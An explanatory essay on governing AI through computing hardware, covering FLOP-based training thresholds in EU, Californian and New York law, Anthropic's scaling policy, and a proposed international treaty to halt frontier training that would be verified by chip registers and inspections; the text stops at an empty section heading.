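# Compute governance and its support among pause, conditional-scaling and national-lead advocates

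## Why computing power can be governed, and who wants to govern it

Compute governance is the regulation of artificial intelligence (AI) through the hardware used to train and run it. "Compute" is short for computing power. The rules cover who may buy or rent chips and data centres, where these are located, and how much computation a company may use on one system before extra duties apply. Some of these rules are already law. In October 2022 the United States banned the sale to Chinese organisations of the chips most relevant to AI, and the European Union's AI Act places additional obligations on general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) describes compute as the most prominent regulatory lever in both enacted legislation and proposed international agreements.

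People who support rules on computing power disagree about how AI should be developed. Some want work on the most capable systems to stop until someone can show that it is safe. Others want the work to continue under safeguards, and still others want their own country and its allies to stay ahead of rivals. They all favor governing hardware for the same practical reasons.

### Training, inference and the FLOP

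Most current AI systems are neural networks, mathematical functions with billions of adjustable numbers called weights. Training means setting the weights. A developer feeds the network enormous amounts of text, images or other data, measures how far its outputs are from the desired ones, adjusts the weights slightly, and repeats. Inference means using the finished model, as when someone types a question and a computer applies the weights to produce an answer.

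Training a model takes far more computation than generating a single answer (inference), but a popular model generates many answers. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim et al., 2024) cites company estimates that inference made up 60% of Google's machine-learning energy use in 2019–2021 and 90% of the machine-learning workload at Amazon's cloud business. A rule about large training runs therefore covers a minority of the world's AI computation, though that part produces new capabilities.

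Developers do both kinds of work on specialised processors. Around 2010–2012, researchers began training networks on graphics processing units (GPUs), chips designed for rendering images. In the policy literature, an AI chip is a high-end data-centre processor for AI work, such as Nvidia's H100. The term normally excludes gaming cards and phone chips.

Computing work is measured in FLOP, or floating-point operations, each a single addition or multiplication of numbers with a fractional part. FLOP measures the total amount of work, while FLOP/s measures speed, and most proposals make no sense if the two are confused. President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023, which the Trump administration revoked in January 2025, used both. It required developers to report training runs above 10²⁶ operations, and owners to report computing clusters faster than 10²⁰ operations per second. A cluster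 of exactly that speed, running at full capacity, would reach the training limit in 10²⁶ ÷ 10²⁰ = 10⁶ seconds, or a little under twelve days.

Sastry and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation used to train notable AI systems doubled about every six months, growing 350-million-fold in 13 years. Over the same period, the computation that a dollar of GPU bought doubled only every two to two and a half years, an increase of less than a hundredfold. The rest of the growth came from higher spending. Developers spend more because the returns have been dependable. A model's average error in predicting the next word falls along a smooth curve as computation, data and model size increase. Performance on particular tasks is harder to forecast, and some abilities have appeared abruptly.

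### Four properties of compute

A resource can matter to AI and still be hard to govern, as talent is. Sastry and colleagues, nineteen authors from OpenAI, the Centre for the Governance of AI, Cambridge and elsewhere, make the general case for governing compute. They argue that it is detectable, excludable and quantifiable, and that its supply chain is concentrated. They also score the other ingredients of AI, and the finished model, on the same properties.

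| | Compute | Data | Algorithms | Talent | Trained model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detectability | High | Low | Low | Medium | Low |
| Excludability | High | Medium | Low | Medium | Medium |
| Quantifiability | High | Medium | Medium | Low | Low |
| Supply chain concentration | High | Low | Medium | Medium | High |

These scores are the authors' judgements. The authors acknowledge that their focus on deep learning, which requires unusually large amounts of computation, biases them towards concluding that compute is important.

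Large AI clusters are detectable because of their size. A cluster of 20,000 H100s draws more than 25 megawatts, excluding cooling and networking, and sits in an industrial building that needs permits and a large grid connection. But seeing the building reveals little about the work inside it, and most large data centres also run ordinary software. The chips are also harder to find than their detectability suggests. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) reports that the research group Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to an owning company, but identified the facilities holding only 15% of them. Epoch used public sources and looked only for large sites, so a government with inspectors and intelligence agencies should do better, though it is unclear how much better.

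Access to chips can be restricted because they are physical objects with finite capacity. While one user occupies a chip's capacity, nobody else can use it, and whoever holds the chip can cut its power or network connection. Most developers rent their chips from cloud companies, which can refuse a customer. Data and algorithms are harder to restrict because, once published, they can be copied for almost nothing and no owner can recall the copies. In the 1970s, the US government tried and failed to restrict access to the RSA encryption algorithm.

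A trained model has the same weakness, since its weights are a file that a thief can steal or a company can post online, and a single copy runs on comparatively few chips. Sastry and colleagues therefore conclude that rules on the use of AI cannot prevent the worst harms alone. Some regulation has to apply during development, before there is a file to leak, and compute is the input to development that a regulator can most easily monitor.

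Quantifiability is the least contentious of the properties. Inspectors can count chips, and each chip has a known speed, memory and communication bandwidth. These figures measure capacity or effort, but not danger. Training compute is a rough proxy for what a general-purpose model can do, but a poor one for a specialised model, such as one built for military use, that needs little computation and may still be hazardous.

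Computing power is easiest to govern at the largest scale. Better algorithms reduce the computation that a given capability requires, and developers are learning to spread one training run across several sites. Either trend shrinks the installations that a regulator has to find.

### The supply chain in 2026

An AI chip begins as a design, usually by Nvidia, which had over 90% of the market for data-centre GPU designs when Sastry and colleagues wrote. A factory then prints the design onto silicon. The Taiwanese firm TSMC nearly always does this for the most advanced chips. In 2020 it had about 90% of contract manufacturing in the most advanced classes of chip, and Samsung had the rest. TSMC depends on lithography machines that project circuit patterns with extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light. Only the Dutch company ASML builds these machines, which took decades and billions of dollars to develop.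 In the last major step, packaging, the manufacturer joins the processor to stacks of high-bandwidth memory, which supply data fast enough to keep the processor from sitting idle.

These chokepoints still hold. Koopmanschap and Barten find that ASML is the only maker of EUV lithography machines, TSMC fabricates almost all advanced logic chips, and SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make all the high-bandwidth memory. They also find that no other company matches TSMC's advanced packaging in scale or yield. A regulator who wanted to count every new frontier chip would therefore have only a handful of factories to visit.

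The chip industry may not stay this concentrated until the hardware controls that a treaty would most need are in wide use. In 2023 Huawei was already selling phones with a Chinese-made chip of the 7-nanometre class, and some analysts think that other methods could replace EUV, though much less efficiently. Ansari argues that the opportunity to govern compute is shrinking. The controls a treaty would most need are also the least mature. According to an estimate that Ansari cites, they would take 18 months to four years to develop, then four more years to spread widely enough.

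### Three programs for the same hardware

Being able to control computing power doesn't settle what that control should be used for. In the field's founding paper, Sastry and colleagues list possible uses that include reporting large training runs, shifting AI development between countries, and changing the overall pace of progress. Although they agree that computing power can be used to govern AI, they say they differ significantly over which of the mechanisms, if any, would be desirable.

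Advocates of the **pause program** want an international agreement to stop developing the most capable AI until someone can show it to be safe. The fullest statement of this position comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which has long warned of human extinction from AI. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) argue that developers are not on course to solve alignment, the problem of making an AI system pursue the aims people intend, before they build systems substantially smarter than humans at every cognitive task. Training sets a model's weights automatically, and engineers cannot read its goals from the weights or write in different ones. They consider no available safeguard good enough, and want the United States and China to lead a coalition that caps training runs,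 monitors AI chips and restricts some research, possibly for decades.

They openly acknowledge the drawbacks, which include lost benefits and the loss of the American lead in AI. They also concede that the political will does not yet exist.

The proposal relies on monitoring hardware because the parties would not trust one another. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States stopped alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months, so each side needs proof that the other has stopped. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) of the proposal explains that software is considerably harder to monitor than nuclear weapons, but that the hardware passes through a few bottlenecks.

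Supporters of the **conditional-scaling program** hold that development may continue as long as developers meet safeguards set in advance for each level of capability. "Scaling" means building more capable models, chiefly by using more compute. The representative text is the Responsible Scaling Policy of Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, Anthropic first issued the policy in September 2023 and promised to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate protections in place before the next level. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) still committed the company not to train or deploy models that could cause catastrophic harm without measures that keep the risk acceptable.

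In February 2026 the company loosened that promise. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), the July edition, separates what Anthropic will do regardless of others from what it recommends for the whole industry. Anthropic declines to follow the industry-wide list unilaterally, citing a collective action problem. It argues that if a careful developer stops while careless ones continue, the careless ones set the pace and the careful one loses its chance to do safety research. The program, which began with one company's promise, therefore now depends on rules that bind its competitors.

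The policy's own triggers depend on what a model can do, such as significantly helping someone with an undergraduate science degree make a biological weapon. Compute is useful when legislators need a trigger that officials can measure from outside.

Advocates of the **national-lead program** believe that the best way to make AI safe is for their own country or its allies to stay ahead of rivals. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argues in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that democracies should lead. He expects AI to become the dominant source of military and economic power, so that a nation three years behind could resemble medieval swordsmen facing Second World War marines, and he fears that autocracies would use it for permanent repression. He therefore wants democracies to share chips and chip-making equipment among themselves, deny them to adversaries, and make their coalition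 attractive enough that others want to join.

Amodei explained the link between a lead and safety more clearly in an interview with ChinaTalk, a publication on China and technology. He worries that if the United States and China are neck and neck, each will find it rational to keep pushing and nothing will restrain either. On this reasoning, a lead gives the leader room to be careful. MIRI rejects this strategy because it considers racing towards superintelligence more dangerous than giving up the lead.

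One person or organization can support parts of several of these programs. In the same essay in which he argues for denying chips to adversaries, Amodei proposes mandatory third-party testing for every model above a compute threshold, which would write conditional scaling into law. Anthropic has also moved towards the pause program. In June 2026 it called for a way to slow or stop development if systems begin improving themselves faster than society can manage, but warned that unilateral slowdowns could backfire, according to The Irish Times' *Anthropic calls for plan to pause AI development if society struggles* (2026). On 30 November it delayed its newest frontier model by six weeks and urged federal training pauses, as Johnson (2026) reported in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*. The delay falls far short of an international halt to training,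 but federal training pauses were never part of Anthropic's scaling policy.

In the MIRI report *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) observe that export controls concentrate AI chips in fewer countries and so reduce the number of governments that a verification regime must include. They also allow that strong export controls and very strong security around model weights might preserve the American lead and make an international agreement unnecessary, at least for a while.

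### Four tools and one question

Four tools recur in the proposals of all these advocates. A compute threshold is a quantity of compute above which a rule applies. Chip tracking records where AI chips are and who holds them, from factory to disposal. Know-your-customer (KYC) checks, an idea from banking, require cloud providers to verify who is renting their computing power and, in some versions, for what purpose. A hardware-enabled mechanism is a function built into a chip or its firmware that reports or limits how or where the chip is used.

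A treaty inspector could use a registry of AI chips to confirm that no signatory is secretly training a forbidden model. A domestic regulator could use it to find a company that owes a safety test, and an export-control officer could use it to notice a shipment that never reached its declared buyer. All three would support a bill to create the registry, but they might disagree about whether Chinese officials may read the American entries.

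The political scientist Peter Haas held that a network of experts forms an "epistemic community" only if its members share, among other things, a common policy enterprise, meaning a set of practices directed at a set of problems that they believe will improve human welfare. Supporters of compute governance share some practices, but they want to use the same tool for different ends, so it is unclear whether they share a policy enterprise.

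## Compute thresholds as triggers for safety duties

Before a compute threshold can trigger a duty such as notification or safety testing, the developer has to estimate how much computation its training run used. For most language models, a single multiplication gives a good estimate.

### Estimating the size of a training run

A language model learns from tokens, which are words or fragments of words. For each token, the computer performs about two operations per parameter (another word for a weight) to make a prediction, and about four more to work out how each parameter should change. Total training compute, C, is therefore roughly

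C ≈ 6 × P × D,

where P is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. The European Commission (2025) offers this formula in its guidelines for general-purpose models. It applies to large "dense" models, in which every parameter helps to process every token.

Take a model with 70 billion parameters and 15 trillion training tokens:

C ≈ 6 × (70 × 10⁹) × (15 × 10¹²) = 6.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

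Training compute depends on both a model's parameter count and the number of tokens it is trained on. Among the Commission's reference cases, a model with 600 million parameters took more compute to train than one with 3.8 billion (1.3 × 10²³ against 7.5 × 10²² FLOP), because its developer trained it on eleven times as many tokens.

A developer can also estimate compute from the hardware by multiplying the number of chips by the seconds they ran, their peak speed, and the share of that speed they achieved. In one example, the Commission assumes that an H100 peaks at 989 trillion operations per second and achieves half of that. At that rate, 10,000 H100s would complete the 70-billion-parameter run in about 15 days.

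The two methods draw on different records, so an inspector can check one against the other. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the Commission's Joint Research Centre, recommends that developers report both figures, because a large gap between them may indicate a false declaration. Ansari finds that the European, American and British approaches all rely on companies' self-reported figures and have no independent technical means of verifying them.

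Deciding which computation to include is harder. The EU counts "cumulative" compute, which covers pre-training (the long initial run on general text), later fine-tuning, and the generation of private synthetic data. If a developer generates 100 samples and trains on the best ten, it must count the compute used to generate all 100. The European Commission excludes safety testing, failed experiments, and the training of any larger "parent" model whose outputs the new model learns from. It accepts estimates accurate to within 30%. The 70-billion-parameter model would reach the EU's threshold with another 3.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP of countable compute, equal to 59% of its pre-training compute.

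### The lines in law

That run would be illegal under one proposal and would trigger no compute-based duty under any of the enacted rules.

| Rule | Line (FLOP) | Status | The 6.3 × 10²⁴ run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Halt agreement drafted by Scher and colleagues | 10²⁴ | Proposal | Prohibited, at 6.3 times the ceiling |
| EU AI Act | 10²⁵ | In force, with fines since August 2026 | Below, at 63% of the line |
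| California SB 53 | 10²⁶ | Signed September 2025 | Below, at 6% |
| New York RAISE Act | 10²⁶ | Amended March 2026, effective January 2027 | Below, at 6% |
| US Executive Order 14110 | 10²⁶ | Revoked January 2025 | Below, at 6% |

Under EU law, a model trained with more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations is presumed to have "high impact capabilities", meaning that it matches or exceeds the most advanced models. Its provider must notify the Commission within two weeks, evaluate the model, reduce any systemic risks, report serious incidents and keep the model secure. A provider can rebut the presumption by showing that its model poses no systemic risk, and the Commission can designate a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk.

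Companies have had to comply since August 2025, though models already on the market by then have until August 2027. Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to evaluate models, restrict their sale and fine providers up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). According to the Commission's *Article 51* page, which reproduces the Act as it stood on 27 July 2026, the threshold is still 10²⁵. The same article lets the Commission change the threshold through a delegated act, a form of secondary legislation.

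Executive Order 14110 set the American threshold at 10²⁶, with a lower threshold of 10²³ for models trained mainly on biological sequence data. After the order was revoked, California adopted the 10²⁶ threshold in SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act. The state counts the original training run plus any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification, as the law firm Orrick explains in *California’s Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025).

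New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 on the understanding that the legislature would revise it. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) dates the revision to 27 March 2026 and describes it as aligning the act with California's law. Both states now use the 10²⁶ compute threshold to determine who is a frontier developer. According to the law firm Davis Polk, each reserves its heaviest duties for frontier developers with annual revenue above $500 million. New York also cut its maximum penalty for a first violation from $10 million to $1 million, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*.

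### The case for a compute trigger

A law that puts conditional scaling into practice needs some measurable event to start each duty. The argument for using compute runs as follows:

1. Models trained with more computation tend to be more capable, and more capable models can do more damage.
2. A developer knows the size of a training run before it begins, but often learns what the model can do only after it has finished.
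3. Outsiders can check the size of a run without seeing the developer's secrets.
4. The size of a run can therefore tell a regulator when testing is due and when precautions should already be in place.

Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, give the fullest defence of this reasoning. They link computation to danger through a chain of correlations. More computation reduces a model's prediction error, lower error tends to bring greater ability, and greater ability tends to bring greater risk, partly because people use and rely on capable models more. They accept that each correlation is imperfect. For example, larger models did worse on a few tasks. Risk also depends on things outside the model, such as how many people want to misuse it and how well society can absorb an attack.

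The claim about timing is more secure. A large run can occupy tens of thousands of chips, so a company has to plan it in detail and budget for it. Erben and colleagues estimate that a developer would know one to three weeks before the final pre-training run that it will exceed a threshold. They recommend a first notification once the company has allocated the chips, typically three to four weeks before training, and fuller reports once the model exists. Capability tests come too late for some purposes. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) points out that developers often discover what a system can do only after training or even releasing it. By then, someone may already have stolen the weights of a poorly guarded model.

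Outsiders can check compute use, since a cloud company can measure how many chips a customer used and for how long without looking at the customer's data or code. A compute threshold also spares small developers from the duties. At the rental prices Heim and Koessler assumed, the computation for a training run cost about $7 million at 10²⁵ operations and about $70 million at 10²⁶, more than most university groups can afford.

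Heim and Koessler want compute to serve as an "initial filter" that selects models for examination, with the results determining which safeguards the developer must adopt. A company might have to secure a model's weights as a precaution during testing, but could relax that security if the model proves harmless. They compare the filter to the EU's Digital Services Act, which requires risk assessments from online platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. Reaching that threshold triggers an assessment but doesn't imply that the platform is dangerous. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) also recommends using compute as an initial filter, and warns against basing high-stakes decisions on compute alone.

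A compute threshold can work as a filter even if compute is only roughly correlated with risk, because a model flagged by mistake just undergoes an unnecessary test. But it fails if many dangerous models are below the threshold, because nobody examines those.

### Anthropic's fourfold rule

Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy, in 2023, required the company to test its models for dangerous capabilities each time "effective compute" rose fourfold, including during a training run. Effective compute adjusts the raw number of operations for better methods. If a new technique achieves the same result with half the operations, each operation counts double.

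The size of the step determines how often a developer must run the tests. Training compute for notable models has grown about fourfold a year. If better methods also triple the value of each operation in that time, effective compute grows twelvefold, and a frontier developer would reach a new fourfold step about every seven months. Legislators have avoided effective compute because it is hard to measure. A developer would have to run expensive experiments to learn how much its own methods had improved, and outsiders would find the result hard to check.

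*A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) describes the frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind as based on model capability, and regulators' compute thresholds as a proxy for it. Anthropic's 2026 policy is still based on capability, though it no longer includes the promise to pause. A company doesn't need the proxy because it can test its own models whenever it likes, but a government has to decide which companies to ask about their models. The laws therefore still depend on compute, even though the company policies that inspired them now rely on it less.

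### How a fixed threshold ages

On past trends, better methods have cut the computation needed for a given capability about threefold a year. A capability that took 10²⁶ FLOP at the start would, four years later, take

10²⁶ ÷ 3⁴ = 10²⁶ ÷ 81 ≈ 1.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

If the compute needed for a given ability fell threefold each year, it would drop below the EU's line after about 25 months and be close to the ceiling of the proposed halt after four years. *The Closing Window* (2026) collects estimates from threefold to sixtyfold a year. At sixtyfold, the same four-year decline would take about 13 months. A regulator who wants to catch every model with a given dangerous ability would have to keep lowering the line until it covered computers too small and numerous to monitor.

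The largest training runs keep growing, so more models cross any fixed threshold each year. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) extrapolates from past growth to median forecasts of 165 models above 10²⁵ FLOP and 81 above 10²⁶ by the end of 2028, with the number added each year rising. By April 2026 the count was already becoming a practical problem in the EU. *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reported that tens of models would probably pass the EU threshold within months, and that the Commission had not committed to updating it despite appeals from experts and member states.

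Erben and colleagues judge that the EU's threshold now captures too many models, including earlier generations that probably pose no systemic risk. It also misses models close to the frontier. Scher and colleagues estimate that the Chinese company DeepSeek trained its R1 reasoning model with about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP, and that OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B took about 5 × 10²⁴. Both figures are below the EU threshold but well above the ceiling that Scher and colleagues propose.

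These errors matter more for some purposes than for others. If a regulator wants early warning of abilities that no model has yet shown, the biggest training runs are still a sensible place to look. Erben and colleagues note that companies have tended to reinvest efficiency gains in larger models instead of cutting their spending, so the leaders stay above a threshold set near the top. If the regulator wants a list of every model that can already do something dangerous, compute becomes a worse guide each year, because followers reach the same ability with less of it. Erben and colleagues ask which of these the EU is trying to do, and the Act can be read either way.

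### Capability that a training count misses

Algorithmic progress at least happens gradually. Several newer techniques weaken the link between training compute and capability more directly.

Reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and training strengthens whatever scores well, usually follows pre-training. In 2024 Heim and Koessler recommended leaving this stage out when counting a model's training compute. At the time, fine-tuning typically added about 1% to a model's pre-training compute, and at most about 14% among the large models that they knew of. Less than a year later, DeepSeek spent roughly 20% of R1's compute on post-training to improve its reasoning. Erben and colleagues, including Heim, now recommend counting all compute that directly changes the deployed model's parameters. They admit that they probably would not have foreseen the shift a year earlier.

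Counting post-training compute solves only part of the problem. Adding a DeepSeek-sized share of post-training to the 70-billion-parameter run would bring it to about 7.9 × 10²⁴ FLOP, still under the EU's threshold. But an operation spent on post-training can improve a particular skill far more than one spent on pre-training. Heim and Koessler cite estimates that enhancements after pre-training can be worth a 5- to 20-fold increase in training compute. For the example run, that would mean performance equivalent to between 3 × 10²⁵ and 1.3 × 10²⁶ FLOP, while the legal count would barely change. Heim and Koessler doubt that such gains let a small model overtake one from several generations later, partly because some enhancements work better on larger models. They suggest that a regulator could set the threshold ten times lower as a buffer.

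Inference can also add capability. Reasoning models such as OpenAI's o1 generate long stretches of intermediate work before they answer, and their results improve as they use more compute on a question. *Beyond Training* (2026) reviews the existing regimes and finds that they all attach duties only to training compute. It also cites work by Pistillo and Villalobos on four ways to build a frontier-level model while staying under a training threshold: fine-tuning a smaller existing model, reusing components of other models, expanding an already trained model, or using unusually large amounts of compute for inference.

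In distillation, a developer trains a small "student" model on the outputs of a large one. Under the EU's guidelines, the computation used to train the large model doesn't count towards the student's total. Suppose a large model with a trillion parameters, trained on 10²⁶ FLOP, generates a trillion tokens of training data for the student. At two operations per parameter per token, this adds 2 × 10²⁴ FLOP to the student's total, but the original 10²⁶ FLOP are excluded. The original text of New York's act applied to a model distilled from a frontier model if the distillation cost more than $5 million, according to the law firm A&O Shearman. The amended act defines a frontier model by the 10²⁶ FLOP threshold alone.

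Hooker (2024), a computer scientist, drew many of these points together in *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* when the first thresholds were new. The essay calls them "shortsighted and likely to fail to mitigate risk". It argues that better data and training methods have produced much of the recent progress, and that researchers have a poor record of predicting which abilities appear at which scale. Without such predictions, nobody can explain why a threshold belongs at 10²⁵ or 10²⁶, and Hooker found no justification for either number in the policies that adopted them. At the time, no deployed model met the American threshold, although smaller models were already producing toxic text and leaking private data.

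Some of Hooker's evidence is weaker than it looks. The essay cites small models that outperform far larger ones, such as Aya 23, which beats BLOOM with 4.5% of its parameters. But comparing parameters doesn't settle whether compute predicts performance, because a small model trained on a lot of text can use more compute than a large one, as the Commission's reference cases show. Hooker also complained that the rules didn't specify what to count, and the Commission's guidelines have since clarified much of that. Heim and Koessler reply that toxicity and privacy risks call for rules covering every model or particular uses, and that compute thresholds were never meant to address them.

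The objection about prediction has held up better. A government that cannot predict which abilities will appear at 10²⁶ FLOP can still use the number to find the largest developers, but it cannot claim that models become dangerous at that level. *The LLM Mirage* (2026) makes a similar complaint, that security policy in general has defined the frontier by what goes into a model instead of by what the model does in real settings. Transformer, a publication on AI policy, had defended thresholds in *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril*, arguing that frontier language models had consistently been those trained with the most compute. It made that argument when GPT-4 was current, before reasoning models complicated the pattern.

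### Adjustable lines, capability tests and rules for companies

Defenders and critics agree that legal compute thresholds should be adjustable. Hooker proposes a threshold that adjusts automatically to a percentile of the models released that year, combined with an index of several risk measures. Erben and colleagues suggest either setting the threshold one order of magnitude below the largest known training run or formally reviewing it twice a year. They recommend that the EU raise its threshold to 10²⁶ for now, to single out the 10 to 20 most advanced models. Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold* that France and Germany have also pressed for an increase, to lighten the burden on their own companies.

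Raising the compute threshold as frontier models use more compute keeps the regulator's workload manageable. But it also exempts more models that have last year's dangerous capabilities, once developers can reproduce those capabilities with less compute. The European Commission can partly address this by designating individual models that fall below the threshold, but someone has to notice those models first.

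Regulators could instead use capability tests to identify which models need scrutiny. These tests measure something much closer to danger than compute does, and they account for post-training, distillation and inference if testers give the model the same tools and time that a user would have. But they can't be run until there is a model to test. A government that relied on them alone would also have to test a great many models or trust companies to volunteer the right ones. Erben and colleagues propose using the two measures together. If a model performs unusually well for its reported compute, the regulator should investigate, because the developer has either found a better method or understated the compute.

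Lawmakers can also regulate companies rather than individual models. New York's original act defined a large developer partly by whether it had spent more than $100 million in total on compute. A developer cannot escape a spending rule by moving computation from one stage to another, because reinforcement learning, synthetic data and large-scale inference all cost money. The $500 million revenue test that replaced it lacks this advantage. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) treats revenue and expenditure as imperfect proxies too, though easy to administer and predictable for companies. Its own auditing proposal uses a moving definition that covers systems up to 12 months behind the frontier, but it notes that a time-based limit also has problems.

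Company-based rules work best while only rich companies can develop dangerous capabilities. In the findings of *California SB 53* (2025), the California Legislature warns that models from smaller companies, or from behind the frontier, may pose significant catastrophic risk in future and that further legislation may then be necessary. The present law exempts a company with $400 million in revenue from the heaviest duties even if its model exceeds 10²⁶ FLOP, and it doesn't count a company that matches that model's abilities with 10²⁴ FLOP as a frontier developer.

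## Chip tracking and inspection as verification of a halt

The compute thresholds in European and American law depend on what companies report about their own training runs. Governments that agreed to stop frontier training could not rely on self-reporting, because each would suspect the others of cheating. Unlike domestic regulators, advocates of the pause program therefore need a way for one government to check, on a rival's territory, that nobody is training a forbidden model.

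### From distrust to counting chips

The argument starts from the premise that no government will stop its own developers unless it can see that its rivals have stopped theirs. In the University of Oxford report *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025), Harack, Trager and colleagues liken this to the prisoner's dilemma, in which both sides would gain by cooperating but each fears that the other will defect. Verification can break such a deadlock. Late in the Cold War, new ways of checking missiles widened the range of deals the superpowers could make and eventually allowed them to conclude the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty of 1987.

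The agreement that Scher and colleagues propose has to hold even among governments that doubt the danger it is meant to prevent. If superintelligence would kill everyone, including the people who built it, no government would gain by cheating, but governments may not believe that. A leader who thinks the technology is controllable still has a reason to race, and a leader who merely suspects a rival of thinking so has a reason to race first.

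The argument for verifying a halt by tracking chips is that training a frontier model takes thousands of specialised chips, which inspectors can find and count. A government that knows where all of a rival's chips are and what they are being used for would therefore know whether the rival has stopped training such models.

Chip tracking can verify a halt only if it covers all the chips. Counting those in a known data centre is easy, but showing that no unknown data centre exists is much harder.

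### What the draft agreement would require

Scher and colleagues turned this argument into a draft treaty of fifteen articles. The United States and China would be the first members of an Executive Council, which would decide by consensus. A Coalition Technical Body under the Council would coordinate inspections and keep the records. The numbers in the draft are the authors' best guesses, and they expect negotiators to revise them.

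Each party would ban training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP. A developer planning a run between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP would first have to submit its code, its training data and an estimate of the compute. American and Chinese inspectors at the site would then have to approve the run in writing, and either side could refuse. The developer could use only methods on an approved list. Anyone could train a model below 10²² FLOP without approval.

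Models that already exist need a separate rule. By mid-2025 developers had trained between 50 and 100 models with more than 10²⁴ FLOP, and no treaty can recall the many whose weights they had published. The draft lets people keep using such models but prohibits training them further with more than 10²³ FLOP. It also lets the technical body make exceptions, for instance for self-driving cars or medical technology, even above the main ceiling.

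A ceiling below what developers have already built is unusual but has precedents. The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 set limits that required the naval powers to scrap dozens of large warships.

The hardware rules make the training limits checkable. Within 120 days, each party would have to find every cluster on its territory with more computing capacity than 16 Nvidia H100 chips and bring it into a facility declared to the technical body. It would submit a register of the chips' locations, types, quantities and serial numbers, and update it at least every 90 days. Moving chips would require 14 days' notice and the technical body's approval. Broken chips would count as working until inspectors had certified their destruction, since an owner could otherwise report chips as scrap and repair them elsewhere.

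Owners would keep their chips. A large data centre could stay where it is, under monitoring, while the owner of a small cluster might have to move it to a shared site and use it remotely, as cloud customers already do. Chinese and American officials would be able to read each other's entries in the register. The technical body would have to pass everything it received to both governments unfiltered.

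Monitoring of new chips would start in the factories that make processors and high-bandwidth memory, and continue through packaging, sale and installation. A factory that inspectors could not monitor would have to stop making AI chips. Members could normally buy chips from one another, but would need the Executive Council's consent to sell chip-making equipment, because a country might join, build up its own factories and then leave. Sales of chips or equipment to countries outside the agreement would face a presumption of denial. Scher and colleagues regard this as an incentive to join, since only members could own or make AI chips in large numbers without provoking a response.

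Inside the declared facilities, inspectors would check that operators were running existing models and not training new ones. With 2025 methods, training requires far more communication between chips than inference does. Chips connected by slow cables can therefore run existing models but are of little use for a large training run. Inspectors could also use cameras, measure power consumption and rerun declared work. If none of this gave enough assurance, the operator would have to switch the chips off, and inspectors would confirm that they stayed off.

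Under the draft, a party that suspected a hidden site could ask for a challenge inspection. The host country would have to open the site within 24 hours, and could face at most 20 such inspections a year. But each inspection needs the consensus of the Executive Council, so the United States or China could block an inspection of its own territory. A refusal would arouse suspicion, but other parties still would not know what was in the building. The draft relies on national intelligence agencies to make up for this, and forbids parties to interfere with one another's satellites and other remote sensors.

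The draft allows sanctions for violations, then sabotage or seizure of hardware, and, as a last resort, military strikes on that hardware. A withdrawing country would have to give 12 months' notice and surrender or disable its large clusters during that time.

### Why the line is at 16 chips

The limit on unmonitored clusters follows from the limits on training. If a developer achieves 40% of an H100's peak speed in 16-bit arithmetic, 16 of the chips run at

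16 × 989 × 10¹² × 0.4 ≈ 6.3 × 10¹⁵ FLOP/s.

At this speed, a run of 10²⁴ FLOP takes

10²⁴ ÷ (6.3 × 10¹⁵) ≈ 1.6 × 10⁸ seconds,

or about five years. A run of 10²² FLOP takes a hundredth of that time, about 18 days. Someone with 16 undeclared chips could therefore carry out a run that should have had inspectors' approval, but would need years to complete a forbidden one.

Scher and colleagues make assumptions that favour a cheating developer. They suppose that it uses 8-bit arithmetic, which is about twice as fast on an H100, and achieves half the peak speed. Under these assumptions, the forbidden run takes two years and the smaller one about a week.

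Sixteen H100s cost around $500,000 in 2025, so the rule would affect very few individuals. A lower limit would give more security, but inspectors would have to find many more owners and would have less evidence to find them with. The authors think a limit of 16 will already be hard to enforce, though they say it might have to fall to eight.

The calculation assumes that a cheat can't combine many small clusters. On its other assumptions, a government that spread about 1,000 H100s over 63 sites, with 16 at each, would reach 10²⁴ FLOP in 12 days if the sites could work together without loss. The draft prohibits linking clusters like this and bans research into training methods that would make it easier, but the methods are already improving. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) cites work from Google DeepMind in which developers trained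 comparable models with about a hundredth of the communication capacity previously needed between chips. Harack and colleagues assume, as a precaution, that training across many sites will work with little loss.

### Registers, and the chips already in circulation

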